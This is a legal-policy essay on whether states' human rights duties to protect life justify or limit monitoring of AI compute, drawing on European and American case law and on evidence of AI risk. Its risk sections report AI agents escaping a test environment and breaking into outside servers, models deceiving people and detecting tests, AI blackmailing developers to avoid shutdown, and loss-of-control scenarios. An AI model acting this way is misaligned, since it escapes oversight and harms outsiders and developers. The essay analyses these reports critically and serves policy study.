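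The choice between the two arguments depends largely on whether mild monitoring would replace harsher measures. Identity checks might narrow a search if the suspects rented machines from a company that carried out the checks. They would help little if the suspects owned their hardware, used a stolen identity or rented machines in a country that didn't require them. The government might then resort to emergency powers anyway, and people would have borne the burdens of both monitoring and emergency powers. A regulator could examine this in advance by working out when its records would have helped in realistic cases of misuse.

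It also matters which mistake is easier to correct. Parliament can let a monitoring law expire after a few years unless it votes to renew it, require the deletion of old records, and forbid their use for other purposes. A frightened parliament could remove these limits and expand monitoring, but it would have to do so publicly. No comparable measure can withdraw a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it. This favours acting early if such models are likely to appear soon, but the certain burden on customers counts for more if they remain unlikely.

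The argument from future freedom is therefore most plausible for a narrow, temporary duty to report large training runs. Such a duty reveals little about individuals and gives the authorities information they might otherwise seek by harsher means. Identity checks need more justification, since they create records that others could misuse. The argument hardly supports routine inspection of what all customers run (measure (c)), because this would impose today the kind of surveillance that early action is supposed to make unnecessary.

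## The view that the duty must not widen surveillance

Civil libertarians can accept that the state has a duty to protect people from dangerous AI and still deny that the duty entitles it to watch anyone it could not lawfully watch before. As they see it, the duty requires officials to use their existing powers properly. A government that wants new powers must justify them like any other restriction on people's rights, even if it says the duty requires them.

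Limits on the duty to protect life matter more for surveillance than for most precautions. A factory inspection ends once every valve has been checked, but officials could have prevented almost any crime or disaster more easily if they had known more about everybody. If the duty supported every measure that might save a life, rights that people won as a defence against the state would become a reason for the state to read all private correspondence, and that reason would grow stronger as the public became more afraid.

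People who hold this view can still support AI regulation, such as strict safety standards for developers or even a ban on some models. Such rules restrain the people who create the danger without requiring officials to look through customers' files.

### What *Osman* allowed the police to leave undone

The argument can start from the passage in *Osman* about respecting other people's rights while preventing crime, where the European Court of Human Rights referred to due process and to the guarantees of liberty and privacy in Articles 5 and 8.

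This passage comes before the Court's test for a breach, in its explanation of how far the duty extends. Privacy therefore helps to define the duty and is not only weighed against it afterwards. Police officers do not breach the duty by staying outside a house if they could discover the threat only by searching it illegally.

The Osman family lost partly because the Court would not fault officers for leaving their powers of arrest, search and seizure unused when they reasonably believed they lacked the level of suspicion those powers required. The judges did not expect the police to bend that requirement, even though the man it protected turned out to be a killer. By the same reasoning, an official with a vague worry about a cloud customer but no grounds for a warrant would not breach Article 2 by not searching the customer's files.

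But this part of *Osman* concerned officers working under existing law and does not settle which laws a parliament may or must pass. The framework duty can require powers that do not yet exist. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), the Court faulted Finland because its law gave the police no way to identify whoever had posted a sexual advertisement in a child's name. The claim that the duty never creates new powers is therefore too broad. A more defensible claim is that any power a state creates in the name of the duty must meet the same conditions as every other power.

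### The hijacked airliner and the search for sleepers

A German case tested the duty to protect in far more extreme circumstances. In January 2003 an armed man in a stolen sports plane circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He eventually landed, but the incident came little more than a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and parliament responded with the Aviation Security Act. Section 14(3) allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone was going to use it to kill people and nothing else could prevent this. A group of lawyers and an airline captain, who all flew often, complained that the Act would let the state kill them if their plane was hijacked.

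The Federal Constitutional Court struck the provision down on 15 February 2006, partly because the Basic Law limits the use of the armed forces inside Germany. The court also held that the state would treat innocent passengers and crew as mere objects if it deliberately killed them to save others, which the guarantee of human dignity forbids. It made no difference that they might be about to die anyway, because a life has the same protection however little of it remains. Officials on the ground would also often have to decide without knowing what was happening on board.

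The court acknowledged that the people on the ground also had a right to life and that the state owed them protection. It gave the authorities wide discretion over how to provide that protection, but held that they may choose only means that the constitution permits. The duty could be a reason to choose one lawful measure over another, but not a justification for an unlawful one. If only the hijackers had been on board, saving the people below could in principle have justified shooting the plane down, because the hijackers were responsible for the danger.

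A company that checks a customer's identity does not kill anyone, and the state may limit the right to privacy for good reason, unlike the right to dignity in German law. The judgment explains how the duty to protect works but does not rule out monitoring.

The court decided a more relevant case about seven weeks later. After September 2001, German police forces had collected records from universities, residents' registration offices and the central register of foreigners, and searched them for men who fitted a profile of "sleepers", terrorists who live inconspicuously until it is time to attack. A Moroccan student challenged the searches. The court ruled that the police may screen data in this way only when there is a concrete danger to something as important as human life or the security of the state, and that the general threat since 2001 was not enough. It added that the state's duties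 to protect are limited by the ban on disproportionate interference with people's rights.

A German government that wanted to search all cloud customers' records for signs of AI misuse would have to show that the search was compatible with this decision, and a general fear of misuse looks a lot like the general threat that the court found insufficient. A size threshold would be easier to defend than the police profile because it selects customers by what they do rather than by their religion or origin, and it does not imply that any of them is a criminal.

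### Positive obligations and the data of a whole population

In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a state's positive obligations could justify mass surveillance. France and Belgium required telecoms companies to store traffic and location data, which show who contacted whom, when and from where, for all their customers. Belgium's Constitutional Court asked whether such a law might be acceptable if it also served the state's positive obligation to enable the police to identify people who sexually abuse children.

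The EU judges accepted that the Charter can impose such obligations, citing *Osman* and *K.U.* But they held that these obligations cannot justify such a serious interference with the rights of almost the entire population without even an indirect link between the people whose data companies keep and the purpose of keeping it. They also held that the Charter's right to liberty and security does not oblige states to take specific measures against crime.

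The same court considered a milder law in *SpaceNet* (2022). eucrim's *German Rules on Data Retention Not in Line with EU Law* explains that Germany required providers to keep telephone and internet connection data for ten weeks and location data for four. The German court that referred the case thought these limits might make a difference, but the EU judges still found the law incompatible with EU rules. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *PRESS RELEASE No 156/22* (2022), a state may order the general retention of traffic and location data only when it faces a serious threat to national security. To fight serious crime, it may order targeted retention, or general retention of IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet.

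German law also limited when officials could look at the stored data. According to the law firm Wiggin, these safeguards did not help because retention and access are separate interferences, and each needs its own justification. Strict rules on access therefore cannot make up for unjustified retention. An authority that monitored AI could not justify collecting everyone's usage records by promising to open only a few of them.

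The positive obligations in these cases were duties to fight crime, including serious crimes against children, but not to prevent thousands of deaths at once. A government could fairly argue that preventing a catastrophe deserves more weight. EU law allows for that argument in its national security exception. In *La Quadrature du Net* the court allowed general data retention only in response to a threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable, only for a limited period, and only if a court or an independent body could review the order.

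An ongoing worry that someone may one day misuse AI would probably not meet these conditions. The *Osman* threshold does not apply when a state merely defends a law it has passed, but a similar threshold applies if the law requires companies to keep data on nearly everyone's communications.

### When rights demand coercion

Scholars of criminal justice were uneasy about positive obligations years before anyone applied them to AI. In *Positive Obligations and Criminal Justice: Duties to Protect or Coerce?* (2012), the legal scholar Liora Lazarus argued that a duty to protect one person can amount to a duty to coerce another, because courts that tell a state to prevent harm may in practice be telling it to arrest, punish or restrain somebody. She has been especially wary of a general "right to security", since a government can present almost any policy as serving it. Coercion then looks like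 respect for human rights, and its critics seem to be arguing against rights.

Natasa Mavronicola and Laurens Lavrysen's edited collection *Coercive Human Rights* (2020) examines states' duties under the European Convention to criminalise, investigate and punish. In her chapter, Mavronicola warns that such duties can lead the state to coerce more than protection requires. They can also weaken the right if judges interpret it narrowly because finding that someone violated it would call for punishment. And a focus on punishing individuals can divert attention from the conditions that made the harm likely.

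The warning about diversion applies easily to AI. If officials think of catastrophe as something a malicious customer might cause, they will look for malicious customers and may neglect how securely a developer stores its models or whether it tests them before release. A state could meet much of its framework duty by regulating developers, without learning anything about their users.

But neither work is about monitoring computing power, and neither shows that a duty to coerce is always a mistake. In *Opuz v. Turkey* (2009), the authorities repeatedly dropped proceedings against a violent husband after his wife and her mother withdrew their complaints, and he later killed the mother. Turkey argued that further intervention would have breached the family's rights under Article 8. The Strasbourg court rejected this defence because interfering in private life may be necessary to protect someone.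 The worry about coercion is much weaker when the state knows both the attacker and the victim than when it wants to search everyone else for unknown attackers.

### What privacy groups say about AI

Privacy groups have so far paid more attention to governments' use of AI than to possible government monitoring of the people who build it. In its September 2026 article *The harms are here*, the British civil liberties group Liberty accepts that extreme risks from AI deserve scrutiny. It wants the government to act where those risks prove "dangerous and imminent", as in cyber security. The phrase resembles the *Osman* threshold, although Liberty was making a political argument and not interpreting Article 2.

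Most of the article is about harm that AI already does. Liberty describes how police arrested Alvi Choudhury because facial recognition had wrongly matched him to a suspect in a city he had never visited. It also points out that British police and intelligence agencies used to have more cameras and data than their staff could use, and that AI removes this limit. The point also applies to compute monitoring, since an agency that collected customers' files could now use AI to search all of them.

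Privacy International's *response to the inquiry of the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2025) calls for independent oversight of every part of an AI application's design and use. The group wants the overseers to be able to carry out regular audits that companies cannot refuse by citing trade secrets. It also warns that AI encourages the mass processing of personal data, and that intelligence agencies may be using AI to analyse financial records, medical information and intercepted messages in bulk.

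The committee concluded in September 2026 that the UK needs an AI bill to protect human rights. Privacy International complains in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline for the government's response has passed without any commitments.

These demands are compatible with considerable official inspection, provided that officials inspect companies and their systems. An auditor examining a developer's model may need its trade secrets but seldom needs its customers' names. Neither group appears to have taken a position on compute monitoring, so neither should be counted as a supporter or opponent of the three measures.

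In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) criticise the focus on catastrophe. They argue that treating risk as a property of the model hands responsibility to the leading AI companies and technical experts, and pushes aside questions of rights and accountability. One of their examples is a US export control order that led the developer Anthropic to suspend access to a new model in the summer of 2026. Officials cited national security and a possible way around the model's safeguards, which Anthropic disputed, but they gave no clear process or standard of evidence. The government later lifted the restrictions.

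That order restricted a product, not anyone's privacy. But a government that explained so little about that may explain as little when it orders surveillance, which is a good reason to make it justify surveillance to a judge.

### Safeguards or a ban

The Strasbourg court has been more willing than the EU court to accept mass surveillance. *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) concerned bulk interception, which Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, had made public through leaks. British agencies tapped internet cables and searched what they collected, much of it from people not suspected of anything. The Grand Chamber held that the decision to run such a system to detect threats to national security falls within a state's margin of appreciation. It did not need the duty to protect life to reach this result.

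The judges were stricter about how the system worked. In their view, the intrusion deepens as the agencies move from collecting messages to searching them automatically, and then to having an analyst read some of them. They required safeguards at every stage, including independent authorisation at the outset and independent review afterwards.

The United Kingdom lost because a minister, not an independent body, approved the warrants, because warrant applications did not have to state the categories of search terms, and because analysts could use terms linked to a particular person without prior internal approval. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque thought the safeguards the majority required were still too weak, and warned that the majority had opened the gates to an electronic Big Brother in Europe.

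The judgment weighs against the view that human rights law forbids watching people without suspicion. If a state may intercept the communications of millions under proper safeguards, it is hard to see how asking a few companies about their training runs could be unlawful in principle. But civil libertarians can also rely on the judgment, because the Court insisted on independent authorisation even though intelligence agencies nearly always say that they are protecting lives. A government that cited AI catastrophe would have no obvious claim to an exemption from that requirement.

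Inside the EU, a government would have to satisfy both courts. A national law on cloud customers' data could have every safeguard that *Big Brother Watch* requires and still fail at the EU court because it covered too many people.

### From everyone's messages to a few large customers

The data retention and interception cases concerned systems that collected ordinary people's data. Compute monitoring above a high threshold would cover some companies, universities and public bodies. The EU court objected to keeping data on people who had not even an indirect link to the purpose of keeping it. A customer who rents enough machines to train one of the largest models has such a link even if she is innocent, because the feared danger comes from the kind of work she does. Governments license people who handle explosives for much the same reason.

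The rulings apply to cloud companies in one respect, because the court also held in *La Quadrature du Net* that the EU's data protection regulation prevents states from making hosting providers keep personal data generally and indiscriminately. A law that required detailed usage records for every customer, including people who only store holiday photographs, would conflict with this rule. But the court let states require communications providers to keep data on all users' civil identity, which shows who they are but not what they do, and the Strasbourg court accepted compulsory registration of mobile phone customers in *Breyer v. Germany* (2020). Identity checks (measure (a)) are similar to both of these requirements.

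Businesses can also expect less protection than private individuals. In *Bernh Larsen Holding AS and Others v. Norway* (2013), tax inspectors demanded a copy of everything on a server that three companies shared, including employees' private correspondence. The Strasbourg court found no breach of Article 8. It gave Norway a wider margin of appreciation because the demand targeted companies, and it was satisfied with the safeguards against abuse. A government could cite that precedent in defending even measure (c), inspection of use, at least for a single company's files and a limited purpose.

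Measure (c), though, can affect many more people than the customers themselves. One customer may run a messaging service on rented machines, and another may store the records of several hospitals there. Officials who searched those machines for a dangerous training run could see the private data of millions of people. Nearly all of them would have no link to the danger, so the EU court's reasons for protecting a whole population would apply again.

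A technical check that showed only the size of a computation would avoid most of this problem. Officials who wanted to read its contents would be in much the same position as the police in *Osman*, and would need some reason to suspect that particular customer.

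## Whether governments know enough about AI risk to be bound

A state fails in its duty to protect life only if its officials knew or should have known about the danger. How much they must know depends on which cases a court follows. *Osman* requires a real and immediate risk to life, while *Öneryıldız* requires an activity that officials know is dangerous by nature. The Strasbourg climate and toxic waste judgments require a serious and sufficiently ascertainable threat, which must still be fairly close in time.

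Officials know more about some AI dangers than about others, so a court would have to apply these thresholds to each scenario separately. Someone might use a model to help make a biological weapon. AI systems might attack hospitals, power grids or other infrastructure that lives depend on, with or without instructions from a person. Or developers might permanently lose control of an AI system.

### What officials have heard

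Some warnings about loss of control have come from inside the British state. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords reminded a minister that the head of MI5, the domestic security service, had spoken of "potential future risks" from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". According to Westminster Brief, the same member quoted the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, which had described a worst case of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The House of Lords Library prepared a briefing for members on the MI5 warning.

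Scientists have given governments similar warnings. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, an opinion piece, dates the institute's warning to December 2025 and cites the International AI Safety Report, an expert review whose latest edition appeared in February 2026. The review describes scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. According to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said tests had shown that the most advanced models can deceive people and recognise when they are being tested.

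Officials can also consider recent events. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI software. CNA's *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* adds that Anthropic, Meta and other companies have reported similar incidents while testing agents. In September, OpenAI classified its GPT-6 Astra model as Critical in cyber capability, the highest level on the company's scale.

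Developers have even warned investors. When Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in November 2026, it devoted almost a third of its filing to the risks its models could pose, according to CBS News's *With new Democratic Congress incoming* (2026). Such a filing is better evidence than an interview or an advertisement, because investors may sue over a false statement. But they may also sue over an omitted risk, so companies tend to list every risk they can think of.

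### AI risk as a human rights matter

On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that he shared "the concerns of industry insiders" that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. According to CNA, he said AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. He asked the countries that host AI or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines. He also called for independent verification and for companies to cooperate more closely on security.

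A week later Türk repeated the warning in an open letter to states and AI developers. He wrote that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change", according to The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that he called companies' voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" to address the harms AI already causes or to stop advanced models from getting round human safeguards.

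These statements matter because a senior human rights official treated catastrophic AI risk as part of his subject and addressed governments directly, but they do not bind those governments. The High Commissioner runs the UN's human rights office and, unlike the Human Rights Committee, does not decide complaints. His call for states to agree on new red lines is not a ruling that they already have a duty to draw them.

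The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published its conclusions, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), on the same day as Türk's letter. The committee, drawn from both Houses, had received more than seventy written submissions and held ten hearings. It opened one hearing with Stephen Hawking's prediction that AI would redesign itself ever faster and supersede humans, and asked what this would mean for the human race.

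The committee nevertheless focuses on equality, privacy, and the right to an effective remedy. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, software that flags workers for disciplinary action, and face recognition in public places. It does not mention the right to life in its summary.

The committee's recommendations go further than those examples suggest. It wants a new AI Bill to ban the development and provision of very powerful AI, such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, that risks causing "widespread and very serious harm, including the capacity to evade effective human control". The precise list of banned practices would follow a public consultation, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026). The committee left this ban out of its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address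 severe human rights risks* (2026). According to a legal summary on Mondaq, it also wants to require developers of powerful models to submit new ones to the AI Security Institute for testing.

Someone arguing for a duty to act could cite the proposed ban as evidence that a parliamentary human rights committee considers the danger grave. The proposal is much weaker evidence that Article 2 requires a ban, because the committee can recommend any law it thinks wise.

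Ministers had until 14 November to reply (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, *AI & Human Rights*, 2026). A government spokesperson had initially said that AI creates opportunities and risks, and that the UK has the world's best-resourced security institute to develop standards and safeguards (MyJoyOnline, *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*). When the deadline passed without commitments, Privacy International and other groups sent a protest letter to the Prime Minister and the Minister for AI. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, accused the government of lacking urgency. He said a wait-and-see approach would lead it to notice growing risks too late (TRT Haber, *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, "Call from the British Parliament for an AI law").

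As Rijo points out, the government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Ministers could therefore hardly say they were unaware of the subject, but the promise was not an admission that those models endanger life.

### Whether a warning proves knowledge of a risk

Türk's speech is good evidence that governments know experts are arguing about the danger of AI, but it adds little evidence that the danger exists. He relied on what industry insiders had said, whereas the experts at Ümraniye had examined the rubbish tip themselves. He did not elaborate on the nature of the risks, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*, though a spokeswoman for his office mentioned failures that could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions.

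Repetition can also make the evidence look larger than it is. Peers, librarians and campaigners have all cited the same few sentences from MI5 and the AI Security Institute, so a judge should ask how many bodies examined the danger themselves. The same caution applies to The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a declaration by AI leaders, Nobel laureates and former heads of government. They wrote that "a government's first responsibility is to protect its citizens", which is close to the principle behind the duty to protect life. Their standing gives the appeal weight, but they were calling for action and did not report an investigation.

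A warning is better evidence of a risk when the people giving it have examined a system or an incident and can explain how deaths could result. The AI Security Institute tests models itself, and because it is part of the government, a court would probably treat its findings as known to the state. The July break-in also gave officials a specific incident to investigate. Türk's spokeswoman concluded from it that the capabilities of the most advanced AI are growing faster than the safeguards.

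Some legislators have begun to use language close to that of human rights law. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that defines catastrophic risk partly as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, according to CBS News. The Human Rights Committee also refers to reasonably foreseeable threats. But the legislature was telling developers which risks to look for, not finding that any existing model poses one.

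*Pillbox 38* and the German collider order show that even knowledge of a debate can have legal consequences. A government that receives a serious warning about AI should therefore at least investigate it, and what it finds will determine whether it must do more.

### The thresholds applied to three scenarios

The table gives a tentative answer for late 2026. It assumes that the authorities have no information about a particular planned attack, because a credible tip-off could meet the *Osman* threshold for either kind of attack.

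| Scenario | Real and immediate risk | Known dangerous activity | Serious and sufficiently ascertainable threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI help with biological weapons | Not on present evidence | Plausible for a model that gives serious practical help in tests | Arguable, because experts dispute how much AI adds to a known danger |
| AI attacks on systems that lives depend on | Not on present evidence | Plausible now for the testing and operation of the most capable agents | Plausible, though the link to mass deaths needs more evidence |
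| Loss of control | No | Arguable, because agents have already escaped their test environments | Probably not yet |

### AI help with biological weapons

States already regulate laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, so the dispute is about how much AI adds to a known danger.

In a randomised laboratory trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues could not show that AI models from 2025 made beginners significantly better at the work. This is important evidence against a large effect. Such a trial is more informative than a written test of a model's knowledge, because people can have correct instructions and still fail in the laboratory. A government could reasonably cite the result if accused of ignoring a real and immediate risk.

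The trial does not settle the matter for later models. Its result was not statistically significant, but there may have been a real effect that was too small or too variable for the trial to detect. The participants were also beginners, so the trial provides little evidence of how much a model would help a trained biologist. A government that relied on it for years without testing newer models would be in a much weaker position.

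The framework duty probably depends on tests of particular models. If the AI Security Institute found that a model gave serious practical help with a pathogen, the state would know of a specific hazard, as the Turkish authorities did after the experts' report. The hazard would be worse if the developer had already published the model. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that MPs heard evidence that some models can't be reliably recalled once they have been widely copied.

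A court would probably want evidence that someone intended to kill and had the materials for a biological attack before it called the risk from such a model immediate. A complainant might argue that the risk was already immediate in the sense used in *Öneryıldız*, because it would last as long as the copies did. But the danger in that case was methane, which can explode without anyone intending it to, and a biological attack can't happen without such a person.

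### AI attacks on systems that lives depend on

The case for a framework duty is strongest for cyber attacks. The July break-in happened during testing and harmed a company other than the one that ran the agents, so developers can endanger outsiders before they release a product. This danger to outsiders resembles that of the industrial activities in *Öneryıldız*. The break-in is also hard to dismiss as one firm's mistake, because similar incidents happened at other companies.

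OpenAI's Critical rating supports the same conclusion, because the company put its own model at the top of its scale. But the rating measures what the model can do, not how likely anyone is to use it for an attack or how well OpenAI's safeguards would prevent one.

Breaking into a software platform is also very different from killing people, so a complainant would have to explain how an attack could reach a hospital or a power grid, and why staff and backup equipment would not keep people alive. This gap in the evidence is smaller than in the other scenarios because hospitals and power companies already depend on networked computers that attackers can reach. Officials can test parts of the argument by measuring how far an agent gets in a simulated network.

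The timing is less certain. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worried in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm that could take over the entire internet, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*. If he is right, the threat is close enough to meet the test in the climate cases. One executive's forecast is not enough to make the threat ascertainable, but a government that knew of the forecast and the break-ins would need a good reason not to investigate.

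A court that accepted this argument would have to define the dangerous activity narrowly. The Joint Committee on Human Rights observes that AI includes email spam filters as well as powerful tools for scientific discovery. The evidence supports rules on how developers contain and supervise their most capable agents, but it gives no reason to treat all AI development as dangerous.

### Loss of control

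The July incident is also evidence about control, because the agents got out of the environment OpenAI meant to keep them in. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the Joint Committee cited the incident to show that AI systems can ignore or override instructions. Together with Bengio's point about deception, the incident shows that some steps towards a loss of control are more than theoretical.

But the AI Security Institute warned of an irreversible loss of control. People can shut down an agent that has escaped a test, repair the servers and change the test. A catastrophe would require a system that people could no longer stop, and the argument that one will exist depends on predictions about models nobody has built. Neither MI5 nor the institute claimed otherwise. MI5 spoke of potential future risks, and the institute spoke of a worst case.

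Anthropic has rated the misalignment risk of its Claude Opus 5.5 model as "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company was judging its own product, and its rating is little evidence about models that other developers are training. Under the German sliding scale, a low probability may also be enough to bind the state. Still, a complainant who relies on AI companies' warnings cannot dismiss their reassurances merely because they come from companies. A court should look for the tests behind both the warnings and the reassurances.

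Forecasts vary too widely to resolve the disagreement. Global Issues reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". But John McGinnis considers any harm remote, and even Druzin and colleagues concede that the danger of extinction is unproven.

Averaging these views would not give officials knowledge of a risk. Climate scientists also give a wide range for the remaining carbon budget, but they agree that emissions warm the planet. The disagreement about loss of control includes whether it will ever happen, so the threat is probably not yet sufficiently ascertainable.

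The incidents might still be enough for a court to treat the training and testing of the most capable agents as a dangerous activity. The state would then need rules on containment and supervision, and a way to learn about accidents. But this would not in itself require the state to follow the Joint Committee's recommendation to stop developers from building more powerful systems.

### What officials should have found out

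The duty also covers dangers that officials should have known about. The AI Security Institute has no statutory powers, and developers deal with it voluntarily. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law, these include having no legal powers to access models, no independent checks on developers' safety claims, and no compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses. MPs heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have met them. Former employees said that contracts and financial pressure can discourage staff from raising concerns.

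A complainant could argue that ministers cannot rely on ignorance they could have avoided. *Öneryıldız* requires procedures for identifying technical shortcomings and human errors, and officials will struggle to identify either if companies can refuse to show them models or report accidents. The break-ins strengthen this argument because governments now know that such accidents happen.

The government would answer that it tests the leading models, and that a voluntary system can adapt more quickly than a statute. It could add that, under *Osman*, courts must not judge officials with hindsight and must let them choose how to use their resources. A court would probably accept that answer if developers gave the institute enough access and ministers acted on what it found. It would be less likely to accept it if a developer had refused access and the government had not pursued the matter.

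The Commons committee also complained that British law does not define unacceptable harms from AI or set risk thresholds. It said ministers must decide which risks society should accept, because they are accountable to Parliament. The German judges in *Neubauer* could hold the German parliament to a temperature goal that it had written into law. A British judge who thought the danger from AI had become too great would have no comparable standard to apply.

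## Which states owe the duty and who could enforce it

A government that knows a great deal about a dangerous AI system may still face no claim, either because its constitution contains no duty to protect life or because no court can hear the person who complains. It therefore matters that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American companies, and that people almost everywhere use their models. The case law most favourable to a duty to protect comes from Europe, where most of the danger would come from AI developed elsewhere. China, the other main centre of AI development, signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it.

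### The United States Constitution

In 1982 officials in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, heard that Randy DeShaney was hitting his son, Joshua. A year later a hospital suspected abuse, and a juvenile court briefly placed the boy in the hospital's custody before returning him to his father. A caseworker then visited every month. She saw injuries on Joshua's head, wrote down her suspicion that someone at home was abusing him, and did nothing more. In March 1984 DeShaney beat Joshua, who was four, so badly that he fell into a coma and suffered severe brain damage.

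Under *Osman*, much would depend on what the caseworker knew. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that her knowledge did not create a duty. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. The majority read this as a limit on what the state may do, not a guarantee of safety. In their view, the framers of the Constitution had left protection from other people to democratic politics. A duty arises only when the state has taken away someone's freedom to look after himself, for instance by putting him in prison.

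The judges also remarked that the county had played no part in creating the danger. Many federal appeals courts have since recognised an exception for cases in which officials themselves put someone at risk. A claimant might invoke this exception in a case about AI, since the federal government buys AI systems and promotes the industry. But courts usually look for a specific official act that made particular people less safe, and general support for an industry falls far short of that.

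In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the US Supreme Court rejected another basis for a constitutional claim to state protection. Jessica Gonzales had a restraining order against her estranged husband when he took their three daughters in June 1999. She called the police in Castle Rock, Colorado, repeatedly that evening, but they did not look for him. Early the next morning he opened fire at the police station and officers shot him dead. They found the girls' bodies in his truck. Colorado law directed the police to enforce such orders, but the Court held by seven votes to two that this did not give Gonzales a personal entitlement to enforcement protected by the Constitution. Even a statute ordering an agency to inspect AI developers might therefore give the public no constitutional claim if the agency failed to do so.

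Gonzales, by then called Lenahan, took her case to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. In 2011 the Commission found that the United States had breached the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man by failing to act with due diligence to protect her and her daughters, although the same failure did not violate the Constitution. The United States does not regard the Declaration or the Commission's recommendations as binding.

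*Juliana v. United States* is a closer parallel to AI because it concerned a danger to everyone. Twenty-one young people sued in 2015, arguing that the federal government had violated their constitutional rights by promoting fossil fuels while knowing that they damaged the climate. In 2020 a federal appeals court dismissed the case by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the evidence of harm was strong and assumed for the sake of argument that the claimed right existed, but held that judges had no power to order and supervise a national plan for phasing out emissions. The dissenting judge compared the government's conduct to shutting down the country's only defences against an approaching asteroid. A lower court later tried to revive the case, but the appeals court ordered its dismissal in 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in March 2025.

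The German judges in *Neubauer* ordered something like a plan for the years ahead, so the German and American legal systems differ about the power of courts as well as the content of rights. Both *DeShaney* and *Juliana* would count against an American who asked a court to make the government prepare for AI catastrophe. Congress can regulate AI developers, but the Constitution gives nobody a promising way to sue Congress if it doesn't.

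### The United States and the right to life in international law

The United States has nevertheless accepted an international duty. It ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, and Article 6 protects the right to life. Under the Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36, the article covers reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private companies. Someone arguing that the United States is in breach could cite a White House strategy for AI research as evidence that the threat is foreseeable. The strategy, updated in 2023, listed "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" among long-term risks.

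That is some evidence of knowledge, but the American government would dispute the duty itself. When the Committee was drafting the comment, the United States objected to what it said about states' duties to people abroad and their responsibility for private conduct. Because the comment is not binding, no one has the authority to settle this disagreement.

American courts are unlikely to enforce the duty. When the Senate consented to ratification of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, it declared that the main articles were not self-executing, which means that a person cannot enforce them in an American court unless Congress passes a law allowing it. The Supreme Court relied on this declaration in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), it refused to enforce even a binding judgment of the International Court of Justice in favour of Mexican prisoners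 on death row, because Congress had not made the judgment part of domestic law, and Texas executed José Medellín a few months later.

An American also cannot complain to the Human Rights Committee, because the United States has not joined the protocol that allows individual complaints. It has accepted a procedure that allows complaints by other states that have accepted it too, but no state has ever used the procedure, and it leads to mediation rather than a judgment. The remaining route is the Committee's periodic review, in which it questions governments and publishes recommendations. The Committee could ask the American delegation what the country is doing about catastrophic AI risk, and campaigners could use the answer at home.

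### How far European duties reach abroad

The European Convention on Human Rights protects people within a state's jurisdiction, which usually means people on its territory. Six young people from Portugal tried to extend this rule by suing their own country and 32 others over climate change. They argued that each state's emissions harmed them wherever they lived.

In the European Court of Human Rights' *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), the Grand Chamber accepted that states control the activities on their territory that cause emissions, that those emissions harm people elsewhere, and that climate change is "of a truly existential nature for humankind". But it held that this did not give the 32 other states jurisdiction over the applicants. A state has jurisdiction abroad mainly when it controls an area or a person there, and controlling something that affects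 a person's interests is not enough. Otherwise, the judges said, states would owe duties to people practically anywhere, and the Convention would become a global climate treaty. The claim against Portugal failed because, as the Law Gazette reports, the applicants had not used the Portuguese courts first. The decision was unanimous.

In the ruling, the judges said explicitly that the seriousness of an issue does not extend a state's duties to people outside its jurisdiction. Someone in Lisbon who feared a model under development in London therefore could not bring a case against the United Kingdom based only on the scale of the catastrophe it might cause.

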